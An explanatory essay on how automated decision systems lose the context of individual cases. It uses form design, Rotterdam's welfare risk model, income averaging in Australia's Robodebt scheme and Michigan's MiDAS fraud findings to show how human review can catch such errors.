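# Digital rigidity: how automated decisions lose the context of a case, and how human review can restore it

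## What digital rigidity is and where it enters a decision

Digital rigidity occurs when an automated system decides a case wrongly because its fields or rules have no place for relevant facts. A case is one person's situation that needs a decision, such as a benefit claim, a refund or an application. Suppose a passenger asks a rail company to refund a cancelled journey that cost £48.00. She fills in the paper form by hand, leaves the address box empty because her address is at the top of the enclosed letter, and posts both. Scanning software misses the decimal point and enters the amount as 4800. One rule refuses any claim for more than the ticket price, another refuses any claim without an address, and she receives a refusal by email the same afternoon. A clerk with the form and letter would have settled the claim in a minute.

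The company had the information it needed, because its record of the case, meaning all that the system holds about it, included an image of the letter. But the rules work on fields, the single slots for an amount, a date or an address, and no rule refers to the image. The context of a case consists of the facts that bear on the right decision but are missing from the record or unused in it, like those in the letter. The misread amount on its own is an ordinary data error. It becomes digital rigidity because the process provides no way to use the letter to correct it. If a clerk had read the letters before refusals went out, the passenger would have been paid, even with the same software. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) makes a similar point about algorithms in general, arguing that nobody can assess their harms apart from the organisation that uses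 them.

Digital rigidity has no settled definition. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses the term, without defining it, for the danger that an agency will lose facts relevant to individual justice when it moves from paper to software.

Digital rigidity is different from a software crash. A program that crashes produces no decision, or an obviously broken one, and a programmer can usually trace the fault. The refund rules ran exactly as written and produced a well-formed refusal.

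Digital rigidity also differs from bias against a group, which appears when somebody compares groups. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes how a US algorithm for enrolling patients in health care programmes used past spending as a stand-in for illness, and so gave white patients higher scores than Black patients with the same health profile. A rigid decision can affect a single passenger with an oddly completed form without changing any group average. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* similarly distinguishes the relative treatment of groups from the question of whether it is fair to use an automated system for a given decision at all.

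When a harsh policy is applied as intended, the objection is to the policymakers' choice. The boundary between harsh policy and digital rigidity is the hardest to draw in practice. Scientific American describes a Human Rights Watch report on a cash-aid programme run by Jordan's government. According to the report, the programme's algorithm rejects any family with a car less than five years old. If officials meant to exclude every such family, the policy is harsh. If they meant to find poor families and used the car as a sign of wealth, then rejecting a family that needs its car to fetch water is digital rigidity.

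Rigidity and bias can also occur together. From 2017, some LGBTQ+ video makers said that YouTube's software hid their videos or cut off their advertising income when a title contained a word such as "transgender". The company denied that such words were the trigger but conceded that its system sometimes misjudges context. If the video makers were right, the software was rigid because it failed to account for what a video was about, and biased because this repeatedly affected the same group of people.

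### Rules and scores

Digital rigidity does not require what most people would call artificial intelligence. A rule-based system is software that applies conditions written in advance, such as "if this field has this value, do that". Dutch child benefit works this way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the computer adjusts the payment when a child turns 6 or 12, and how the parents do not see the underlying decision unless they ask for it.

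A statistical system scores a case using patterns in past cases, and the decision changes where the score crosses a threshold. Scientific American reports an experiment with a program that learned from labelled photographs to judge whether an outfit broke an office dress code. For one version of the program, annotators only described the clothes ("short skirt"), and the researchers converted the descriptions into violations. For the other, annotators read the dress code and judged each outfit themselves. The version trained on descriptions gave harsher verdicts. The researchers suggest that people label more cautiously when they are judging somebody. If so, the way a question to annotators is phrased can make a statistical system lose context before it handles a real case.

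### Four points where context is lost

Sometimes a relevant fact is missing from a decision because nobody asked for it. Palukka, Koski and colleagues (2025), in *Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust*, recorded group discussions among people in Finland recovering from mental illness, most of whom had dealt online with the national benefits agency. One participant was registered as an unemployed job seeker but was also unable to work. The system had no category for someone in both situations, and no official could say what to do next. This kind of loss is the hardest for agency staff to notice, because there is no blank answer to alert them when the form doesn't include the question.

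Sometimes the fact is recorded wrongly, as the passenger's 4800 was. A wrong amount can look as well-formed as a right one. The Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe base decisions on data that other bodies produced for their own purposes, mostly without checking the content. The agencies rely on citizens to report errors.

When the field is left blank, software can at least detect the missing value, and the outcome depends on what its designers told it to do next. The rail company's designers chose refusal, while the Dutch child-benefit agency passes a case to a civil servant when it has too little data, for instance because of a birth abroad.

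Sometimes a fact is recorded correctly, but the rule or score does not take it into account. The image of the passenger's letter is one example. Palukka and colleagues cite another from research by Griffiths: people with irregular pay dates risk losing benefits they qualify for because the automated process makes no allowance for irregular cases. This can happen even when the agency has all the correct pay dates.

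### From officials to system designers

Before computers, the person who applied a rule often met the person it applied to. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) named these officials street-level bureaucrats. They are public employees who deal with citizens constantly, work with considerable independence, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His main examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains why governments find it so hard to remove these officials' discretion, or freedom to judge how a rule applies. Many situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and many require officials to respond to the person in front of them. Rules did not remove discretion either, since welfare regulations, for example, were so bulky and changed so often that staff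 could consistently follow only the most basic of them.

The officials Lipsky described had too many cases and too little time, so they processed people in bulk, at best by benign routines and at worst by favouritism and stereotype. Lower-court judges got through tens of thousands of cases a year without a full picture of each. The clerk can settle the refund in a minute only if the workload leaves a minute for it.

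Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had discretion that they later lost. In the early days, Bovens and Zouridis report, they knew most of the students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

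The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Each automated step then forced it to standardise the step before. A template for decision letters needs a fixed set of categories. Fixed categories allow a standard assessment, which lets the agency work out exactly which data it needs and standardise the form to collect them. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. Under a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

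According to Bovens and Zouridis, the discretion passed from officials to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees, because somebody still has to choose what a vague term will mean. The designers of the student-finance system made one such choice about travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. Designers do not see the individual students, and their mistakes affect not just one student, as an official's would, but every student whose case meets the same condition.

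Zouridis and colleagues limited their account to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under laws with an if/then structure, and left open whether it applies to teaching, nursing and policing. They also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that discretion at the operational level had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. Where the law is complex, staff can still steer a decision by how they enter the facts. But the general direction they describe has held. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes US federal agencies that increasingly require officials to evaluate claims through mandatory software, whose design can matter as much as the text of the rule.

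Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* that officials and software differ in when a category can change. A person who meets a case that does not fit can ask what the rule is for, redraw the category and then decide. An algorithm applies a boundary that its programmers or training data fixed beforehand, and people can redraw that boundary only after the decision, often only once somebody has shown it to be wrong. The paper's example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company made an exception for breastfeeding, and its moderators immediately met pictures that the exception did not settle, such as those where the baby was not actually eating or the child was much older. The moderators argued about what the exception was for and drew a line. A trained image classifier sorts the same pictures by the line it already has, possibly with high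 confidence.

Alkhatib and Bernstein think more training data would not solve this, at least for the cases that matter here. Each additional unusual trait in a person's situation makes the combination rarer, so a dataset ten or a hundred times larger might add only one similar case. The world also changes, and existing data contain no examples of what people have only just begun to do.

Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument is convincing about what a person can do, but much less so about what officials usually do, as Lipsky's overloaded judges suggest. They point out that street-level officials have a long record of prejudice. They also state that their contrast assumes an algorithm needs feedback or retraining before it can change its criteria, and they allow that later systems might weigh how novel a case is before deciding it. A language model that can read the passenger's letter is an obvious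 candidate for such a system.

### Why organisations automate, and when a person looks again

Organisations automate to save money, clear backlogs and treat like cases alike. Consistency is a real benefit. For example, a program with no field for sewing cannot reduce a girl's grant because she sews. There is also a serious case for firm rules even when they cause some hardship. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems, programs that encode specialist rules, fully supported them.

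In the middle of the last decade, computers decided some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens filed each year, according to Zouridis and colleagues, and in 2014 they decided 77% of child-benefit applications. The remaining tenth of the tax returns still left officials with about 1.1 million cases a year. At that volume, returning the other ten million to clerks is unrealistic, so the practical question is which cases a person sees, and when.

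Human review means that a person who can change the decision examines the case. If this happens before the decision takes effect, the organisation bears the burden: it has to pick out the doubtful cases, pay for somebody's time and accept some delay. The passenger would never have known that anything was wrong. Review after a complaint puts the burden on her. She has to realise that the refusal is a mistake, work out which field caused it, and write again, while the company keeps her £48. (Whether reviewers catch the error at either stage is a separate matter, and there are grounds for doubt.)

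That burden is heaviest for the people most likely to need a correction. *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) observes that officials used to forgive some first-time mistakes on forms, and that automation has removed this leniency for people with low literacy, disabilities or few digital skills. It cites Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which researchers found was more likely than a human to treat small mistakes as signs of fraud.

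Review after a decision can also come too late to undo all its effects. Zouridis and colleagues found that some Dutch systems cannot delete a coded decision even after the agency has withdrawn it, so staff can only attach a note that it was wrong. An agency that waits for complaints also learns little from their number about how many decisions were wrong. Under the Dutch system for speeding fines, a camera photographs the number plate, a computer issues a fixed fine, and a public prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals. Few drivers appeal. Some of those who don't were simply speeding, and some may have had a good reason or passed a spot where the sign was missing, but the record of a paid fine is the same for all of them.

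## Turning a situation into data fields

Under the Dutch speeding system, a driver can point out that a sign was missing only by appealing after the fine. A benefit applicant can explain her situation before the decision, but can include only what the form has room for. The people who write the form therefore decide part of the outcome before anyone applies.

Marta, an invented applicant, wants her council's help with her rent of £700 a month. She cleans offices on short contracts and earned £620, £1,140 and £790 in the last three months. Her son Leo sleeps at her flat half the week and at his father's the other half. Her brother paid the rent in the month she earned £620. She could explain all this to an official in two minutes.

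### Which facts to ask for

A sensible way to choose the questions is to list the facts that should change the decision, given the purpose of the benefit. For help with rent, these include the applicant's income, the rent and who lives in the home. Whether to include help from relatives is a policy question. If the council leaves it out, the brother's payment can't count against Marta, which may be what the policymakers want, since he has no duty to pay. But staff also can't see that she was unable to pay the rent herself in one month out of three.

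Extra questions take time, expose private matters and give the applicant more chances to make a mistake. In *Striking the Balance*, a legal study of automation in Swedish social security, Enqvist (2023) cites an official estimate that faulty or outdated information accounted for about three-quarters of the money that Sweden's welfare systems paid out wrongly. The estimate covers both manual and automated decisions. One common cause was that claimants did not know which information mattered. Staff at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency told a public inquiry that self-service had put more of the responsibility on claimants. When caseworkers typed in applications or read scanned copies, they had a chance to notice discrepancies before the decision.

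### Fixed options or free text

Tick boxes and drop-down menus make it harder to leave something out, and they produce entries that software can check against the conditions for a benefit. Enqvist calls this second property structural accuracy, which means that the data are in a form a program can act on. Factual accuracy is whether the data are true. If Marta writes "Leo is with me half the time", her answer is factually accurate, but a rule that requires a yes or a no can't be applied to it. If she ticks "yes" beside "Does your child live with you?", the rule can be applied, but her answer leaves out that Leo is with her only half the time.

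The Swedish agency includes free-text options in all its forms, on paper and online. One of its lawyers told Enqvist that unless the rules prescribe a form, the agency would have to accept an application on "a piece of blotting paper". Online, though, claimants usually have to select another option before the text box opens. Anything they write there will probably need manual handling, and the agency designed its screens so that nobody feels obliged to write. This spares people from wondering what else the authority wants to know, and it also keeps cases moving through the software.

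A free-text field helps only if someone uses what is written in it. When the agency reviewed partly automated sickness-benefit cases in 2019, it found that in 9% of them the assessment had missed information from free text or attachments. Some of that information contradicted the medical certificate or pointed to a different period of sickness. Another internal review that year found that the online form for temporary parental benefit had no free-text field, so parents could not describe a complicated employment situation that might have affected their entitlement. Neither review shows how many decisions were wrong as a result, and Enqvist presents them only as illustrations.

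She concludes that claimants need the chance to argue their case in free text, and that agencies need procedures to ensure the text is taken into account. If a process can run automatically only on highly structured data from claimants, she adds, it may be better not to automate it. She sees much less risk where the conditions are clear and easy to verify. Sweden's general child allowance, a fixed sum for every child under 16, has been fully automated since 1979. A claim like Marta's, with a shared child and uneven pay, is much harder to reduce to a few data fields.

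Free text also preserves only what somebody writes down. Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen (2025), in *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments*, observed caseworkers at Nav, Norway's largest welfare institution. The caseworkers searched several sources for clues and made many small judgements about what they found, but often didn't record their reasoning. A designer who builds a new form from the old case files will miss much of what those caseworkers relied on.

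### How finely to divide a category, and where "other" leads

If the form asks a yes-or-no question about Leo, Marta has to report him as living with her either full time or not at all. Asking how many nights he spends with her would record the shared arrangement. Finer categories also have drawbacks, since applicants have more options to confuse and a statistical system has fewer past cases of each kind to learn from. The council can choose between the two questions by checking its own rule. It needs the number of nights if it pays a reduced supplement for a child who lives in two homes, but a yes is enough if any child who regularly sleeps there counts in full.

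Most lists end with "other", because no designer can foresee everything. If selecting it opens a text box and a clerk reads the answer, the unusual fact is not lost. But if the software stores just the word "other", the council learns only that none of the listed options fitted.

Marta's form might come out like this:

| Field | Marta's entry | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income | £850 | Her average over three months | The swing from £620 to £1,140 |
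| Does your child live with you? | Yes | That there is a child in the home | Leo's half-week at his father's |
| Monthly rent | £700 | The cost of the flat | That her brother paid it once |
| Other support (none, maintenance, other) | Other | That she had some help | Who helped, how often and why |

Each entry is defensible, but together they describe a woman with a steady £850 a month, a son at home all week and an unexplained source of money.

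### Claimants who edit their own records

People who expect a form to misrepresent them sometimes adjust their account before filling it in. Kuseyri (2026), in *Turning noise into signal*, describes fieldwork in Rotterdam's libraries and neighbourhood centres, where advisers and volunteers help people with online applications. Kuseyri, who had also worked as a legal adviser at a local welfare foundation, noticed claimants and advisers negotiating over which parts of the claimant's life were relevant and how to word them to fit the form.

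One claimant, Indra, qualified for a local tax waiver for people on low incomes. When her application was ready, her rent was not due for another week, so her bank balance was higher than usual. The form had a field for her balance, but she feared that the municipality would misread the figure because it would not show that most of the money was already committed. She paid the rent and applied the following week. Nothing in her story suggests that the municipality would have refused her.

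Amir's situation was more serious. He had needed emergency surgery and then lost his job, and his family qualified for several benefits. The application required his wife's citizen service number, which she would not get until the immigration authorities decided her case, probably months later. Officials advised him to apply as a single parent and add her details afterwards. The couple were extremely anxious about this, with good reason, because leaving her out might amount to fraud.

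Kuseyri compares this work to data cleaning, in which researchers remove errors and inconsistencies from a dataset before using it. The two stories show why an agency may not find out that its form is failing. Amir's record would be complete and well-formed, so nothing in it would prompt a second look, even though it described the family incorrectly. Two stories are too few to show how common this work is.

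### How Rotterdam turned notes into numbers

From 2017 or 2018 until 2021, Rotterdam also used a model to score its welfare recipients for the risk that they were receiving money unlawfully. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, published an analysis of the model in March 2023. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the model took 315 inputs about each person and passed them through 500 decision trees, each a short chain of questions about those inputs that ended in a number. The software combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The city then ranked about 30,000 recipients and selected roughly the top 1,000 a year for investigation.

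The model's inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as comments on physical appearance. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a page by the developer of a public interface to the model, reproduces many of the field names, which show how written notes were turned into data. The fields include the number of words a social worker had written, the number of words in the past year's appointment write-ups, and a true-or-false value for a remark about the person's disposition. One branch in a decision tree depended on whether the social worker had written more than 170.5 words.

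Judging by those names, the model used the length of a note, or the fact that it existed, and ignored its content. A note of 200 admiring words would have produced the same value as one of 200 hostile words. Braun and colleagues found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that in their test profile of a migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score. Lighthouse Reports' summary of the investigation, *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), gives the example of low self-esteem. A caseworker might record it as a sign of vulnerability, but the model treated the comment as grounds for suspicion.

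Some of the model's categories were also vague. It counted messages with the subject "other" and relationships of the type "other". Many people had the language code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand, and these people were over-represented in the high-risk group. The outcome that the model learned to predict was also coarse, because past cases were labelled either "yes fraud" or "no fraud". According to a later version of the Lighthouse Reports methodology, "fraud" included unintended breaches, so someone who had misunderstood a form could have the same label as someone who had hidden a job. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random.

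A high score did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. In Gemeente Rotterdam's 2023 letter to the city council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, the city's executive insisted that the resulting check was a periodic conversation with an income adviser, not a fraud investigation. Braun and colleagues, however, report that some checks led to home visits and that small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

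Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021 and later told the journalists that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city was choosing people for checks by random sample and hoped to start using a new, more explainable model that year. By September 2023 it had paused that project too.

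### What counting does to a decision

Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that relying on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. Before an algorithm can use information about a person, somebody has to remove whatever it cannot process, which often includes the reasons for what the person did. Scores then favour whatever is easy to measure, even where something else would be a better guide. In their example, the most consistent way for a college to admit students might be to use only test scores and grades, but the college would then no longer be considering an applicant's unusual experience or the balance of the class. Rotterdam's word counts fit this argument. A caseworker's note might explain how somebody is coping, but the count records only the note's length, which the welfare office would have no reason to consider.

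The case for fixed fields is that free text is slow to read and lets irrelevant impressions affect the decision. Solove and Matsumi themselves quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who values algorithms because they remove "noise", or unwanted variation between people's judgements. Two clerks might well disagree about Marta's explanation, and one might mark her down for her spelling.

Reading free-text answers takes staff time, but the amount is easy to exaggerate. If 10,000 people apply and a tenth of them write something that takes a clerk three minutes to read, the reading takes 50 hours, which language models may reduce. The worry about impressions is sound, but fixed fields can record them too. Rotterdam's model had a field for whether a person lacked "drive and ambition", which recorded a caseworker's impression as a number. Enqvist's argument concerns the claimant's own account of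 her circumstances, and a council can invite that account while telling its staff to keep remarks about appearance out of the file.

### Signs of a bad form

Heavy use of "other" is the easiest sign to count. If a fifth of applicants choose it for one question, the list probably lacks a common situation, and reading a few dozen of their explanations should show which one. Light use is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because claimants like Amir choose a listed option that is false, and if the text box opens only after an extra click, as in Sweden, many people will never see it.

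Repeated calls about the same question are another sign, if the helpline records which question prompted each call. Written complaints can also be a sign. The Municipality of Rotterdam uses a text-mining program to sort open-text customer feedback into categories so that staff can find things to improve.

The most serious sign is that two applicants with identical records should get different decisions. Suppose another applicant has the same four entries as Marta, but her son really does live with her all week and her "other" support is a regular allowance from her parents. If the council's policy would treat the two women differently, no rule or score that uses only those four fields can get both cases right. Collecting the same fields from more applicants will not help. If 200 households have identical records and 150 of them should receive the benefit, the most accurate rule grants it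 to all 200 and is wrong about 50. Staff can look for such groups by taking a sample of applicants with matching records, talking to them and deciding each case afresh. Where the decisions differ, the council needs to add a field for the fact that explains the difference, or have a person ask about it.

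## Amounts that are misread or assigned to the wrong period

Even if the council redesigned Marta's form to ask how many nights Leo spends with her, it could still decide her claim wrongly because of an incorrect amount. Suppose the form has a field for monthly pay after tax, in pounds. The field would accept every amount in the last column below.

| What goes wrong | On the document | In the record |
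|---|---|---|
| Decimal comma read as a thousands separator | 620,00 | £62,000 |
| Two digits swapped | £790 | £970 |
| Wrong currency | 900 zloty (about £180) | £900 |
| Gross pay entered instead of net | £1,260 gross, £1,140 net | £1,260 |
| Yearly amount entered as monthly | £10,200 a year | £10,200 a month |
| Scanning error | £620 | £820 |

Many European countries write decimals with a comma, and software that expects the British format may drop the comma. In the last row, the scanner has read a 6 as an 8, a mistake that language models can also make when reading images.

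### Five checks, starting with the cheapest

A format check tests whether the field contains a number with no letters and at most two decimal places. It catches a letter O typed for a zero, but all six wrong amounts in the table pass. It can catch the decimal comma only if it runs on the characters as they appear on the document, before another program removes the comma.

A range check compares the amount with limits that somebody has judged plausible. A ceiling of £3,000 a month catches the £62,000 and the £10,200 and lets the other four through. Lowering the ceiling to £900 would catch the £970, but it would also stop Marta's genuine £1,140. What happens to a stopped amount therefore matters more than where the ceiling is. The rail company's check against the ticket price was sound, but the company should have sent the claims that failed it to a clerk instead of refusing them.

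Software can also compare the entries with a total. Marta's three months of pay add up to £2,550. If the record has £970 instead of £790, the entries come to £2,730, which is £180 too much. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a difference of 180 suggests a swap. The scanner's misreading of 620 as 820 gives a difference of 200, which is not a multiple of nine. The comparison catches both errors, but it misses any mistake that affects the entries and the total alike, such as giving gross pay throughout.

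A second source can catch these errors. Marta's bank statement would show £1,140 arriving, not £1,260, and £180 for the job paid in zloty. But the second source has to measure the same thing. If the council used an employer's report of gross pay, it would match the wrong £1,260 instead of the correct £1,140. When two figures differ, either could be wrong, or both could be correct but measure different things. If somebody copied one source from the other, both will contain any mistake in the original.

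The last check is to open the original document. All six errors in the table arose between the document and the record, so a clerk with the payslip can find them all. She can't find a mistake that the employer's payroll office made before printing the payslip, and she may not spot a forgery. This check comes last because it takes a person's time. It is worth doing whenever an earlier check fails and before a large adverse decision, because a swapped digit can pass every other check if the form has no total.

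A correct amount can also produce a wrong decision if software assigns it to the wrong dates. Comparing the amount with a second source can even cause this error if that source covers a longer period.

### How averaging creates a debt

Income averaging means dividing the income for a long period evenly among shorter ones. Suppose a woman in Australia earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13, while receiving a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200. Because she earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed, she was entitled to the full 600 and her true debt is zero.

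Software that has only her annual income of 26,000 dollars reaches a different result:

- 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars of apparent income in every fortnight
- (1,000 − 200) × 0.50 = 400 dollars too much benefit in each fortnight she claimed
- 400 × 13 = 5,200 dollars of alleged overpayment

The annual income and the arithmetic are correct, but the averaging has moved 1,000 dollars from each fortnight she worked to one she did not.

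Another man might earn 1,000 dollars in each of the 26 fortnights, tell the agency he had earned nothing, and draw the full benefit in 13 of them. His annual income would also be 26,000 dollars, but he would actually owe the 5,200. If the agency has only the annual totals and what each person declared, it has two identical records that need different decisions, as the council did with Marta's four fields.

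Averaging is reasonable when other evidence shows that the income was steady. A government summary of the later inquiry into Robodebt, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives the example of a recipient who confirms that their income was regular throughout the period. Averaging is least reliable for people with irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness to the inquiry, singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works all summer and studies from autumn can have earnings from both periods in the same annual total.

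### Robodebt

Australia's government used averaging from 2015 to 2019 to demand money from current and former benefit recipients, in the scheme known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the calculation, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the fuller account by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. The Department of Human Services compared the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings each recipient had declared. If they didn't match, the department told the recipient to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or could not show what she had earned and when, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the employment period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. The department then demanded repayment for every fortnight in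 which the average was too high for the benefit paid. It could add a 10% penalty, which in the invented case would be another 520 dollars.

The department had been comparing tax data with declared earnings for years. Before Robodebt, it used the mismatches to pick about 20,000 files a year for a compliance officer to review, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. The officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, required the employer to give more specific payment details. Robodebt kept the comparison but removed most of the officer's work, and from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

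The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments in three tax years, and at 20,000 files a year its officers would have needed 43 years to review them. Some of those recipients had certainly received too much, because irregular earnings are difficult to declare every fortnight. But the Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment. The files that officers had already reviewed had also probably yielded most of the money.

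Many people had no real opportunity to correct the figures, although officials defended averaging as a last resort for those who had not taken that opportunity. Only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. The department sent letters to addresses that were years out of date, and it deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off them to push people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business.

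Others logged on, saw the annual amount their employer had reported, and confirmed it because it was correct. The website did not warn them that the department would average it. According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by late January 2017, or 76% of those who had been through the online process.

The department had reason to expect this before the scheme began. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with debts that officers had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The comparison shows that averaging rarely gave the right amount, but not how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing.

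#### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The law based each fortnight's payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would assess income in the same way as before. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those cases and carried on averaging in the rest.

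Robodebt is a clear example of digital rigidity because its calculation did not account for the dates on which people had worked. But it was more than a design mistake. Senior officials knew about the legal problem, and some of them concealed it, so a better validation check would have made little difference to them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and concluded in 2026 that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the national ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared the other four.

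The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it proposed a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of the process, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

#### How much the government has returned

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and announced refunds the following year. According to the latest totals, in the Federal Court of Australia's June 2026 judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's slightly earlier count put the refunds at 746 million dollars. The government also cancelled the debts that people had not yet paid.

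Compensation is separate from the refunds. A 2021 settlement provided about 112 million dollars. In 2026 the court approved up to 475 million more, after documents from the Royal Commission supported a new claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. SBS News reported that about 125,000 people registered for a share. Most can choose between a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars and an individual assessment, which takes longer but can lead to much more. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives and partners who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can also claim. People whose debts were calculated from income details they supplied themselves in reply to a letter receive nothing.

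As of October 2026, Services Australia, the department's successor, listed fixed payments as due by March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. On that schedule, some people will wait more than eight years after the government gave up the method.

### MiDAS and the accusation of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake about dates and drew a harsher conclusion from it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed unemployment benefits by the week. In many cases the agency spread a claimant's quarterly wages across every week of the quarter and treated the result as evidence that the claimant had been working while claiming benefits.

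Suppose a man earns 1,300 US dollars a week for five weeks, loses his job and claims benefit for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. His employer reports 6,500 dollars. Spread over 13 weeks, that is 500 dollars a week, so he appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of his claim.

Even a genuine overpayment would not have proved fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. MiDAS also had a major fault in importing data, so it often issued fraud accusations based on incomplete information, according to Detroit Free Press reporting in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

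The accusations led to penalties, wage deductions and lost tax refunds, according to Michigan Public (2017), and the state eventually dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Many of the accused had little chance to object in time. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had not given them proper notice in 2014.

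#### Where the 93% and 44% come from

Both figures come from the agency's own reviews of its past decisions. The 93% is easy to confuse with a different figure that the auditor produced from appeals.

| Fraud findings that did not stand | Who counted | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | The agency, 2016 | 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone |
| 85% | The agency, August 2017 | 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone and nobody had appealed |
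| 44% | The agency, August 2017 | 22,589 cases that the computer had started, an investigator had then handled and nobody had appealed |
| 92% | The state auditor, February 2016 | Fraud findings that people had appealed |

Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports 20,965 reversals, the exact count behind the 93%. This first review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. The 85% is the better estimate for fully automated findings because it covers nearly twice as many cases. The 85% and the 44% both appear in the agency's final account, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). There were about 44,000 reversals across the two groups of cases behind those percentages.

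None of these percentages is the share of people who owed nothing. The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. This claim deserves some caution because the agency was judging its own mistakes. Even if the claim is right, the state had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of dishonesty.

The drop from 85% to 44% does not establish the effect of human review, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases they received may have contained more real fraud. The boundary between the groups also moved, as the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May 2017 but 22,589 in August. Even with staff involved, a process in which 44% of fraud findings later fail is a bad one.

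The agency's interim figures help explain why the staff did so badly. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the 6,872 findings that the agency had by then reversed in cases involving staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The staff had the same misleading weekly figures as the computer, and some may have trusted its accusation too readily. Another 15% were reversed after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the agency already had relevant information that had arrived after the decision, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

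#### Redress in Michigan

The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015. By August 2017 it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. Many people whose findings it reversed were not due a refund because the agency had never collected the penalty from them.

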